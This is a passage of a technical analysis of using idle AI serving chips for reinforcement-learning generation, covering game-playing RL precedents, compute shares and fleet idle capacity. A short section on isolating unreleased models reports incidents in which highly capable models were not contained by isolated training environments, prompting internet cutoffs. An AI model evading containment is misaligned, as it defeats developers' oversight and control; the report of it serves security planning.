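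Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long and thinks such projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. It compares them with Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, which volunteers built to simulate proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run the size of GPT-4's, and the machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion. These precedents suggest decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The range is wide because nobody knows how many owners of idle chips would lend them.

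A company with its own serving fleet does not need to recruit strangers, so the main doubt in Epoch AI's forecast does not apply to it. The bandwidth limits and the loss of quality do apply, and Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. A developer might still use the same methods on private links between its own sites. It would then have to decide whether using idle chips as learners at night is worth the extra engineering and the risk of a slightly worse model.

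### Isolation of unreleased models

Developers also have a security reason to keep updates in one place. A site that helps compute an update needs the current weights and usually the optimizer state, which together are everything required to continue the training run. A company that keeps its weights secret therefore has little use for volunteer networks, however fast their connections.

The models' own behaviour adds to the concern. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containing models in sandboxed environments during research. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a month earlier, after a series of incidents, that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links the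 tighter rules to a July incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

A serving fleet exchanges data with the outside world, so it is an awkward place to train a model that its developer wants to isolate. The developer would have to separate the borrowed chips from machines that handle user requests and extend its monitoring to every site involved. The rules OpenAI has described restrict what a model in training can reach, but they do not prevent the company from connecting its own data centres over private lines. They are therefore a much stronger argument against training over the public internet than against training at several guarded sites. Isolation is also a weaker reason than bandwidth for separating updates from rollouts, because a chip that generates rollouts needs a copy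 of the unreleased weights too.

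## Game-playing systems that separated acting from learning

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Google and OpenAI built systems that learned games by playing them, and most of these systems played on some machines and trained on others. The researchers called the machines that played "actors" and the trainer the "learner". A game, or part of one, served the same purpose as a rollout in language-model training. The designs differed in which machines ran the network and which ones updated it. One system, AlphaZero, generated its games on chips that Google had built only for running trained models.

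### From sending gradients to sending games

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) described Gorila, which DeepMind tested on 49 Atari video games. Gorila ran 100 actors, 100 learners and 31 parameter servers, which held the master copy of the weights. (*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) counts 30 servers, for 130 machines in all.) The actors stored their observations, actions and scores in a memory of a million frames. The learners drew random samples from it, computed gradients and sent them to the servers. With about half the training time, Gorila beat a version trained on a single GPU in 41 of the 49 games.

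Gorila's actors and learners were separate programs, but in the experiments each learner trained only on its own actor's games, so 100 learners still computed gradients. That was practical because the network was tiny. Its layer sizes imply about 1.7 million weights, so each gradient took up about 7 megabytes at four bytes per number. The learning method could use games played by earlier versions of the network because it estimated how good each action was, regardless of how it had been chosen. Old gradients were more of a problem, and the servers discarded any computed from weights past an age limit.

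DeepMind's *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) separated acting from learning in the same place that language model developers do now. Its actors sent only their experience, which consisted of observations, actions, rewards and the probabilities used to choose each action, and only the learner computed gradients. In the fastest configuration, 500 CPUs played the games and sent 250,000 frames per second to a single Nvidia P100 GPU. On a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional game world, IMPALA took about 10 hours to match a score that A3C, an older system whose workers computed and sent gradients, reached after 7.5 days. Part of that gain came from using a GPU for the updates, since the distributed version of A3C ran only on CPUs.

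### Correcting for late data

Each IMPALA actor began a stretch of play with the newest weights, but the trainer had often updated them by the time the data arrived, so the data came from an older version of the network. Espeholt and colleagues corrected for this with a method called V-trace.

The trainer keeps an estimate V(x) of the future reward from each situation x. For each step s of a stretch of play, V-trace computes an improved target vₛ for that estimate:

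vₛ = V(xₛ) + ρₛ × [rₛ + γV(xₛ₊₁) − V(xₛ)] + γ × cₛ × [vₛ₊₁ − V(xₛ₊₁)]

Here rₛ is the reward at step s, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The first bracket measures surprise, which is how much better or worse the step turned out than the trainer had estimated. The second bracket carries back the surprises of later steps. The factors ρₛ and cₛ correct for the delay. Both start from the same ratio:

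ratio = (probability the current network gives the action) ÷ (probability the older network gave it)

Each factor equals this ratio up to a cap, which Espeholt and colleagues set at 1. Suppose the older network chose an action with probability 0.4 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.1. The surprise then counts a quarter as much. If the current network would choose it with probability 0.8, the ratio is 2, but the factor is still 1. The trainer also multiplies its change to the action probabilities by ρₛ. When the data come from the current network, every ratio is 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary one. The caps stop a few actions with huge ratios from dominating the update. They also introduce a bias, because the trainer estimates the value of a behaviour somewhere between the old network's and the current one's.

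The correction improved scores on all five test tasks. The average score in a laser-tag game was 31.3 with V-trace and 5.0 without any correction, and in a maze task it was 46.8 with V-trace and 40.3 without. The team then made the data older by drawing half of each batch from a store of past play. This raised scores slightly on every task with V-trace and lowered them on every task without a correction.

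A language model's trainer can compute the same ratio for each token if the generator sends the token's log-probability along with the text. *PipelineRL* (2025), which describes a system for training language models, cites both IMPALA and its successor, SEED RL.

### Bringing the network back to the trainer

Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues (2019), in *SEED RL*, identified three weaknesses in IMPALA. CPUs run neural networks slowly, so the cost of the actors rose quickly as networks grew. Each actor also alternated between running the game and running the network, which often need very different amounts of computing power, so its machine was either underused or slow. Finally, the actors had to keep fetching new weights. In one example, actors together produce 100,000 observations per second, and each fetches a 30-megabyte model every 20 steps. This generates 148 gigabytes of traffic per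 second, only 2 of which are observations.

SEED RL removed the neural network from the actors. The actors ran the games, sent every observation to the trainer's machine and received an action in return. On that machine, some cores of Google's AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), ran the network to choose actions while others computed updates. With two cores for actions, six for updates and 520 CPUs for the games, SEED RL processed 330,000 frames per second, compared with IMPALA's 30,000 on one P100 GPU and 176 CPUs. A smaller SEED RL set-up cut the cost of a billion frames from $90 to $25.

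Google's SEED RL ran the games on other machines but kept the network beside the trainer, because copying weights used far more bandwidth than sending observations. This weakens the case for spreading generation over distant chips. On the same P100 GPU, SEED RL ran at only 63% of IMPALA's speed because the GPU had to choose actions as well as compute updates, but it needed only 44 CPUs where IMPALA used 176.

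### OpenAI Five

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of Dota 2, a strategy game between teams of five, in April 2019. Its network had 159 million weights, about 100 times as many as IMPALA's larger one. OpenAI used three pools of machines, whose sizes varied over the ten months of training:

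| Job | Machines | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the game | 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs | about 30% |
| Choosing actions | 500 to 1,440 GPUs | about 30% |
| Computing updates | 480 to 1,536 GPUs | about 30% |

Overheads took the remaining 10%. The GPUs in the middle row did much the same work as serving chips. They collected requests from many games into batches of about 60, ran only forward passes, and fetched new weights from a central store.

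At first, the actors sent their data only at the end of a game, which could last two hours. Some data were thousands of updates old by then, and Berner and colleagues found the resulting gradients "often useless or destructive". They changed the system so that actors sent about half a minute of play at a time and the network that chose the actions was at most about one version, or 32 updates, behind. In smaller-scale tests, data about eight versions old (some 256 updates) slowed training significantly, even though that delay was only a few minutes. The tests covered only roughly the first week of training, so they don't show whether a more skilled network would have been as sensitive to old data.

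### AlphaZero

The best precedent for using inference chips in training is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from scratch by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the games and 64 second-generation TPUs computed the updates. The first-generation chips could run models but were not built to train them. The later version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018, reports fewer training chips and a much longer run for Go.

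| | Preprint, 2017 | Journal version, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation TPUs playing games | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Second-generation TPUs computing updates | 64 | 16 |
| Playing chips per training chip | 78 | 313 |
| Training time for chess | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Training time for shogi | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Training time for Go | 34 hours | 13 days |

The main text of the journal article does not explain the change. By either count, playing used far more chips than training. The individual chips were not exceptional. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), compares a first-generation TPU's speed at running networks to that of the Titan V, a commodity Nvidia graphics card.

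AlphaZero needed so much generation because it searched before every move. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. To choose a move, the program ran 800 simulations, each of which followed promising moves through the tree of possible continuations to a new position, which the network then judged. The search produced a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ended, the rules supplied the result z, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The trainer minimised

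loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term teaches the network to predict results, and the second teaches it to choose the search's moves without searching. The playing chips therefore ran the network hundreds of times to produce one training position, while the trainer needed only one forward and one backward pass each time it used that position.

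The published figures also suggest that each playing chip worked alone. The program took 40 milliseconds to choose a chess move, so 5,000 chips working separately would choose about 4 billion moves in nine hours. DeepMind reported 44 million games, which makes about 92 moves per game, counting both players' moves. That is a normal length for chess. If each chip did work alone, a game took less than four seconds of one chip's time, and the playing chips would not have needed fast links to one another.

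Delay also appears to have been less of a problem for AlphaZero than for OpenAI Five. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated its training games with the best network so far and replaced that network only when a new one won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with the latest weights. Both programs reached superhuman strength, so the method could evidently learn from games that a somewhat older network had played. A likely reason is that the network is trained to copy the result of a search, and a good move that an older network found by searching remains a good example after the weights have changed.

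### What carries over to language models

Language model rollouts, like games, are independent of one another. Wu and colleagues relied on this when they sent rollouts to GPUs whose owners could reclaim them.

The data that actors send back are even easier to move for language models. An OpenAI Five player observed about 16,000 values at each of some 20,000 steps in a game, or 320 million values in total, twice as many as the network had weights. A 32,000-token rollout from a trillion-weight model is only about one eight-millionth the size of the model's weights.

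Language model training can also tolerate some delay between generating data and learning from it, but the game systems differed in how much they tolerated. The learning methods in Gorila and AlphaZero could use older play, and IMPALA used a correction to learn from it. OpenAI Five's training suffered when the data were minutes old. Language model training is closer to IMPALA and OpenAI Five, since methods such as GRPO adjust the probabilities of what the model itself wrote and do not learn from search results as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's ability to learn from older games is therefore weak evidence that old rollouts are harmless.

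### Where the precedent stops

The game-playing networks were small enough to fit on one chip. OpenAI Five's network, the largest here with a published size, would take up about 0.3 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A trillion-weight model needs at least 25 H100s just to run, so 5,000 H100s would make at most 200 generators. A serving fleet for a model that size already has its chips in suitable groups, so the main obstacle is sending out new weights. In SEED RL's example, sending weights to the actors took about 70 times the bandwidth of sending observations back. If one generator made all 512 such rollouts for an update of a trillion-weight model, it would receive about 15,000 times as much data in new weights as it sent back. SEED RL's solution was to keep the network beside the trainer, which doesn't help a developer whose spare chips are somewhere else.

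Chess also takes very little compute to simulate, since a program can apply the rules almost instantly. A language model that writes software may have to wait while a sandbox installs packages and runs tests. OpenAI Five is a better guide to that case than AlphaZero. Its games were slow, and OpenAI spent about as much on the CPUs that ran them as on the GPUs that chose the actions, so extra GPUs alone would not have produced more games.

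Self-play also solved the problem of finding enough useful tasks, which language model developers still face. AlphaZero could play 44 million games from one starting position and keep learning, because its opponent was always as strong as it was and wins were never automatic. A fixed set of mathematics or coding problems does not get harder as a language model improves. Once the model solves a problem every time, further rollouts on it contribute nothing to a GRPO update.

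Scoring also differs between games and language model tasks. The rules of chess give an exact result, whereas a test suite can pass a faulty program and a model acting as verifier can misjudge an answer. Not every game system had a simple score, however. OpenAI's team used its knowledge of the game to add rewards for events such as collecting resources, and found them important for successful training. Winning was still an exact check on whether those choices had worked. Among language model tasks, mathematics problems with a checkable answer come closest to having such a check.

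DeepMind assigned 5,000 chips to AlphaZero's self-play, and neither paper describes them as spare. The run shows that chips built only for inference can generate most of the data for a successful training run, but not that a developer can get the same result from chips that must serve users during the day.

Two of the other systems came a little closer to that situation because they learned on an unsteady supply of machines. Gorila ran on a cluster that was busy with other tasks, and Nair and colleagues built in safeguards against machines that slowed down or disappeared. OpenAI changed the size of its training batches many times as more or less computing power became available. Neither team described sharing chips with a service that had promised its users fast answers.

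## How much of reinforcement learning is generation

AlphaZero used up to 313 game-playing chips for every training chip, while OpenAI Five used about as many GPUs to choose actions as to compute updates. Language models fall somewhere between the two. A serving fleet can take over generation much more easily than updates, so generation's share of the work limits how much the fleet can contribute. Estimates of that share range from 25% to more than 90%, partly because some are based on arithmetic operations, some on chips and others on elapsed time.

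### Share of operations

For each token, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about twice as many. Training on a token therefore takes about six operations per weight, the rule that Magic, a company developing coding models, uses to compare pretraining runs in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Generating a token takes only the forward pass. If the generator processes k tokens for every token that the trainer uses, then

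generation's share of operations = 2k ÷ (2k + 6).

When the trainer uses every token once, k is 1 and generation accounts for 25% of the operations. In practice k is higher, because training systems throw away rollouts that take too long and often drop groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. When the system generates 2.5 tokens for each one the trainer uses, generation's share is 45%, and at three tokens it is half. The same rule applies to prompts and tool output if the generator keeps them in its key-value cache and processes them only once.

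By this count the trainer usually performs most of the operations, but operation counts are a poor guide to the number of chips each job needs, because memory speed limits decoding. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu's 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, assumes that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%. Its appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning, so these are rough guesses. Kourabi and Patel argue from the same memory limit that Amazon's Trainium chips suit Anthropic's reinforcement learning partly because their memory is cheap.

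### Share of elapsed time

The most careful published timings come from *RollPacker*, by Gao, Zhao and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs, running synchronously with groups of eight rollouts and answers of up to 16,000 tokens.

| Task | Rollouts | Scoring | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
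| Mathematics | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Tasks scored by a second model | 71% | 7% | 22% |

The scoring in the last row is also inference, since a model of 7 billion weights acted as the verifier.

The group found much the same for agents, which take many turns and receive feedback after each one. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed five synchronous steps of models with 8 and 32 billion weights on 16 H800s, using two simple simulated environments, FrozenLake and ALFWorld. Rollouts took over 70% of the total time, which included weight transfer.

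*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure, stating that generation typically takes over 90% of the runtime. It cites the paper on OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework, for this number. Its own experiments, which trained models of 4 and 8 billion weights on eight GPUs, did not measure it. If outside chips could do all the generation instantly, a run that spends 72% of its time on generation would go at most 3.6 times as fast, whereas a run that spends 90% could go ten times as fast. The measured 70% is the safer figure for synchronous training, although it comes from small models on small clusters.

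Even the 70% overstates the amount of work that could move, because it includes time GPUs spend waiting. In the RollPacker measurements, three-quarters of the answers ended within about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000. GPUs that had finished their short answers sat idle until the last long one was done. Gao and colleagues collected the tasks that produced long answers and ran them together in occasional separate steps, which made training on the code task 1.48 times as fast. If the whole saving came from the rollout stage, generation's share of the time fell from 66% to about half, with no extra chips.

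Waiting also limits how much extra chips can speed up a synchronous run. More chips let more rollouts run at once, but each rollout still has to produce its tokens in order. When the ROSE team gave the 8-billion-weight model more GPUs, the rollout stage shortened by 28%, from 607 to 435 seconds. The team considers this a favourable case because 77% to 86% of the tokens in its agent tasks were prefill, which extra chips speed up well. In tasks with one long answer and no feedback, decoding takes up most of the time in the slowest rollouts, so extra chips help less.

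### Matching the generator to the trainer

Asynchronous training removes much of the waiting, and there the useful measure is how many chips each side needs. Chen and colleagues treat the system as a queue. The generator adds finished rollouts and the trainer removes them. If the generator is too slow, the queue empties and the trainer waits. If it is too fast, rollouts grow stale in the queue and the trainer eventually rejects them. Throughput matching means choosing the two groups of chips so that their rates are equal:

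trainer's rate = rollouts per update ÷ computing time per update

generator's rate = (rollouts in progress ÷ time per rollout) × share of rollouts accepted

The slower rate sets the speed of the whole run. When a model learns to write longer answers, the generator slows down for two reasons. Each rollout takes longer, and fewer rollouts fit in memory at once because their key-value caches grow.

The first of the team's experiments was the Qwen3-235B run on coding problems, with 512 rollouts per update. It used 192 Nvidia H200 GPUs as the generator and 64 as the trainer. The trainer could consume 2.75 rollouts per second, but the generator delivered only 1.95. At those rates the trainer computes an update in 186 seconds, while the rollouts for the next one take 263 seconds to arrive, which is why it waited about 30% of the time. The generator that would have kept it busy is

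192 × 2.75 ÷ 1.95 ≈ 271 chips,

or 79 more than the run had. Each copy of the model occupied eight GPUs, so in practice this means ten more copies on 80 GPUs. The run would then be 41% faster with 31% more chips. A hundred borrowed chips would do no more for its speed than 80, and neither would a thousand, unless the trainer grew too. A trainer of 128 GPUs would need a generator of about 540, if both sides scaled perfectly.

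The team could also have closed the gap without borrowing chips, by discarding fewer rollouts. It launched more rollouts than it needed, stopped once it had enough, and discarded 60% of them in this run. If a discarded rollout uses as much compute as a kept one, raising the accepted share from 40% to 56% would have let the original 192 chips match the trainer's rate. Zhou and colleagues' software saves unfinished rollouts and continues them in the next step, which raised tokens generated per second by 8% to 44% in their tests on small models. Better scheduling is therefore an alternative to spare serving chips, and it requires engineering effort but no extra hardware.

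Generation's share of the chips can also be much larger than its share of the operations. With 60% of the rollouts discarded, k is about 2.5, so generation accounted for roughly 45% of the operations but used 75% of the chips. Each generator chip did about a fifth as much arithmetic as a trainer chip did while it was busy.

The second experiment trained GLM-5, another large open model, with 128 H200s each for the trainer and the generator. The trainer waited 74% of the time. Chen and colleagues put the trainer's rate at five times the generator's, although a 74% wait implies a factor of about 3.8. A balanced run would have needed between 360 and 510 more generator chips, depending on which factor is used.

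Part of that shortage came from the choice of tasks. The model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, so the system filtered out the rollouts for those problems. If every problem had produced a usable group of rollouts in the same time, the generator would have delivered about 2.2 times as many useful rollouts, but the trainer would still have been about twice as fast as the generator. Adding chips would have been an expensive way to make up for poorly chosen tasks.

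The right split between generator and training chips also changes during a run. In the GLM-5 experiment, the average number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51. In one ROSE test, the number of rollouts needed for a step reached 5.7 times the normal batch, because the system kept sampling until it had enough groups with mixed results. A developer that buys enough generator chips for the most demanding step leaves many of them idle during the others. These swings are a better argument for borrowing serving chips than the average shortage, which a developer could fix by dividing its own chips differently.

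With generation and training in balance, generation would occupy about 81% of the chips in the first experiment and 79% to 83% in the second. The trainer also waited at least 30% of the time in the team's other two experiments, which mainly exposed problems with sandboxes. Four-fifths is therefore a reasonable working figure for asynchronous training on coding tasks, although the first two experiments used only 256 GPUs each and the ratio depends on how efficient each side is. The Qwen trainer reached just 10.5% of its chips' peak arithmetic speed. Improving it would increase the number of generator chips needed to keep it busy, while better serving software would reduce that number.

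*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in a much larger model. Cursor, which makes a popular coding assistant, applied reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights. The team used a more precise number format for the backward pass than for the forward pass, since the backward pass was "not a bottleneck on system-wide RL efficiency". The extra precision made updates slower, but faster updates would not have sped up the whole system much.

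### Reinforcement learning's share of a training run

Generation may take four-fifths of the chips in reinforcement learning, but a frontier model also needs pretraining, and almost none of that work can move to serving hardware. How much the serving fleet can contribute to training therefore depends as much on the size of the reinforcement learning stage as on generation's share of it, and the public evidence on that size is poor.

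Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team used about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. They thought Google had probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at its 2025 launch, and more for Gemini 3, though still little compared with other laboratories. These are outside estimates, and post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Such figures go out of date quickly, because a stage that starts at 5% can grow twentyfold before it uses as much compute as pretraining.

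Cursor has published the highest figures. Composer 2, released in March 2026, began with Kimi K2.5, and Cursor then trained it further. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished one. For the next version, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own part at 85%. Composer 2.5 uses the same base model, so the two statements can be compared, provided that Cursor counted the same way each time:

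| Model | Base model's share | Cursor's share | Cursor's compute ÷ base model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 25% | about 75% | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 5.7 |

Cursor's own spending thus nearly doubled between versions. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, some of it went to synthetic tasks. The model began to get most training problems right, so the company used 25 times as many of these tasks as before and made them harder during the run.

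But 85% is an upper limit on reinforcement learning's share, because it includes continued pretraining, in which Cursor trained the base model on a large amount of code. Cursor also had a reason to stress its own contribution, since Robinson gave the first figure after users had discovered that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Moreover, Composer is a specialised coding model that started from someone else's pretraining. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, which will have to cover all of that model's pretraining.

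The latest disclosures from the leading laboratories do not settle the question. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That total combines pretraining and reinforcement learning. At almost the same time, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pretraining loss since its first models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could do many times more of it without changing the curve.

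There are at least signs that reinforcement learning's share of compute is growing. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell in November, said that complete, frontier-level post-training was rapidly moving beyond the reach of groups without large resources, much as pretraining had by early 2023. More efficient pretraining also raises the share. Magic reports that its pretraining recipe matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the operations. If a developer split its compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, then halved the compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning would take two-thirds of the total without having grown.

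### The ceiling

The largest part of a training run that could move to serving chips is

ceiling = reinforcement learning's share of training × generation's share of reinforcement learning.

Suppose a developer devotes half of a run's chip time to reinforcement learning, and generation takes 80% of that half. Generation then accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the run's chip time, which is the most that could move to spare serving chips. If all of it moved, the training cluster would have 60% of its original work left and could finish at most 1.7 times as fast.

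| Case | Reinforcement learning's share | Generation's share of it | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training at 5% of pretraining, as in the Qwen estimate | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Equal split | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Composer 2.5, counting all of Cursor's training as reinforcement learning | 85% | 80% | 68% |

Both shares must use the same unit, and published figures often leave the unit unclear. If the equal split refers to operations, reinforcement learning takes more than half of the chip time, because it uses chips less fully. The midpoints of the ranges in Denain and Wu's main text are 25% of peak speed for pretraining and 12.5% for reinforcement learning. At those speeds, reinforcement learning takes two-thirds of the chip time and the ceiling rises to 53%. If both shares are counted in operations, with generation at 45% of reinforcement learning, the ceiling for the same run is 23%. Chip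 time is the better unit here because a developer that borrows serving chips wants to free chips in its training cluster. Statements about a model's total operations, such as McCandlish's, must be converted to chip time before they can be used to estimate how many chips could be freed.

Generation's share of reinforcement learning also depends on what generator chips cost the developer. The 80% figure applies to developers who pay for them. A developer that could generate rollouts almost for free might produce three times as many and train only on the most informative, leaving the trainer's work unchanged. Generation would then take 92% of the chip time in reinforcement learning. The training cluster would not finish any sooner, however, so the additional rollouts would be worthwhile only if they led to a better model.

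Final training runs also use only part of a laboratory's research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that they accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models. A ceiling of 40% of the final run therefore equals 4% to 9% of all research compute. The ceiling for a whole research programme may be well above 9%, because some of the other work is generation too, and synthetic data generation could move almost entirely to serving chips.

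## How much serving capacity is idle

If a developer divides a run's chip time equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, up to 40% of that time could move to serving chips, provided the serving fleet has enough idle capacity. That capacity takes three forms. Whole machines sit idle when most users are asleep. Other capacity is held in reserve so that a burst of requests lasting a few seconds doesn't delay anyone. A chip can also leave most of its arithmetic units and memory unused while it processes a request. A developer can lend whole machines to training without changing how it serves users. Using the other two forms requires running training work on the same chips as user requests, which is much harder. Published figures often combine all three, so a high percentage may be a poor guide to how many machines a training run could borrow.

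### Machines that are free at night

A fleet that is large enough for the busiest time of day has, over the whole day,

idle share = 1 − average demand ÷ peak demand.

DeepSeek has disclosed more than most developers about this. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints the company's own account of one day's service, from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025, Beijing time. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models occupied 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average, and each node is a server with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives the same numbers. On average, then, 51.25 nodes were free:

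51.25 ÷ 278 ≈ 18% of the peak fleet

51.25 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 9,840 GPU-hours a day.

DeepSeek said that it runs its service on all nodes during the day and moves some to research and training at night. At its assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the free time was worth about $19,700 a day. Research could have received at most 18% of serving capacity that day, because a node does nothing useful while it changes jobs. Both dates were working days, however, and a weekend might have freed more.

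The free hours are concentrated in part of the day. If they all fell within eight hours of the night, DeepSeek had about 154 nodes to lend then, more than half of its peak fleet. That averages to 410 free GPUs over the whole day, which is similar to the 360 to 510 extra generator chips that Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 experiment lacked.

In the same account, a node that only decoded produced about 14,800 tokens per second. At that speed, the 1,230 free node-hours a day would yield about 66 billion tokens, or two million rollouts of 32,000 tokens. If rollouts needed as much prefill per output token as DeepSeek's user requests did, the yield would fall to about 38 billion tokens. DeepSeek also spread each decoding unit over 18 nodes, so it could not have used free nodes this way until 18 were free at once.

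Runway's daily cycle is deeper. Dorsey and Kafonek report that demand peaks around 9 a.m. Eastern Time, bottoms out around 8 p.m. and can fall below half of its peak, even though the company has users around the world. If demand swung evenly between its peak and half of that, it would average 75% of the peak, and a quarter of the fleet's time would be idle.

Runway cannot recover all of that. It divides the week into five windows, such as weekday nights and a weekday peak from 8:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m., and needs enough production GPUs in each window for the busiest minutes. Moving a node between the production and research clusters takes 20 to 60 minutes, so a node that leaves production for ten hours spends 40 minutes to two hours of that time, or 7% to 20%, moving there and back.

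Each research team's guaranteed share stays on nodes that are always reserved for research. Jobs on nodes borrowed from production stop and rejoin the queue when production needs the machines. Rollouts tolerate these interruptions better than gradient updates do.

ROSE (Gao et al.) plots a 24-hour trace of requests to a Microsoft service, in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average traffic.

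| Source | Peak ÷ average | Idle share of a fleet sized for the peak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, nodes in service | 1.23 | 18% |
| Runway, if demand swings evenly between half and full | 1.33 | 25% |
| Microsoft trace, requests per minute | 1.7 | 41% |

The DeepSeek figure is the most realistic of these for a language model, because it counts machines that a company actually took out of service. The other two are shares of demand, and a developer would have to resize its fleet continuously to free that much capacity. But DeepSeek's figure comes from a single day almost two years ago, and demand could vary much less or much more over the day at a company with a different mix of customers.

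### The margin for bursts

A fleet with just enough chips for average demand would make users wait whenever more requests than usual happened to arrive. Runway sets its margin with queueing theory, a field that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang founded in 1909 to work out how many circuits a telephone exchange needed. Its main quantity is

utilization = requests arriving per second ÷ (number of chips × requests each chip finishes per second).

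Dorsey and Kafonek give the example of 100 GPUs that each finish one request per second. If 95 requests arrive per second, utilization is 95%. If arrivals jump to 110 per second for two minutes, the queue grows by 10 requests per second and reaches 1,200. When demand returns to normal, the queue shrinks by only 5 requests per second, so it takes another four minutes to clear.

Waiting time grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − utilization). Dorsey and Kafonek put the average wait at roughly 10 times the time needed to serve one request at 90% utilization, 20 times at 95% and 50 times at 98%. Those multiples hold for a single chip. Waits are shorter in a pool because a waiting request goes to whichever chip finishes first. For 100 chips at 95% utilization, Erlang's formula gives an average wait of about a tenth of the serving time.

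This is why large pools can run fuller than small ones. Random arrivals vary by about the square root of their average number, so a hundredfold increase in demand needs only ten times the margin. A rule of thumb called square-root staffing turns this into a number of chips:

chips needed = load + β × √load

Here the load is the average number of chips that demand would keep busy, and β is a safety factor. According to Dorsey and Kafonek, utilization of about 70% is safe with 4 GPUs, and utilization above 95% is safe with 400. A β of 0.72 reproduces both figures.

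| Chips in the pool | Average load | Margin | Safe utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 40 | 35.7 | 4.3 | 89% |
| 400 | 385.9 | 14.1 | 96% |
| 4,000 | 3,954.7 | 45.3 | 99% |

The rule assumes that a chip handles one request at a time, which suits Runway better than a language model service. A group of chips running a language model processes many requests at once, so batch slots are a better unit of capacity than chips.

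Dividing a fleet among many models also increases the margin. Ten models with 40 chips each need ten margins of 4.3, or 43 chips, three times the margin that one pool of 400 needs. Runway's software deals with this by adding GPUs one at a time, always to the model with the worst queue. It stops when 98% of requests to each model meet their latency target in a simulation based on the past seven days of traffic. The remaining GPUs are available for research. Dorsey and Kafonek say there is no trade-off, since production now uses fewer GPUs and its users wait less. That is plausible if the old allocation was poor, but a company that had already tuned its fleet would not get both improvements.

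Real traffic is burstier than the rule assumes. In three five-minute stretches of the Microsoft trace, Gao and colleagues found that the busiest second had 4.22, 1.58 and 1.73 times the average traffic. If 400 independent requests arrived per second on average, the busiest second in five minutes would be only about 15% above the average. Chance alone produces a peak of 4.22 times the average only when traffic is very thin, around one or two requests per second. If the service was busier than that, many requests must have had a common cause, such as a program that sent them together, and a large pool gives less protection against such bursts.

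A developer cannot lend out this margin as whole machines, because they would return too slowly to handle a burst of requests that lasts a few seconds. Gao and colleagues found that a GPU needs tens of seconds to load a model and start serving again, even when it stays in the same cluster.

### Chips that are occupied but not busy

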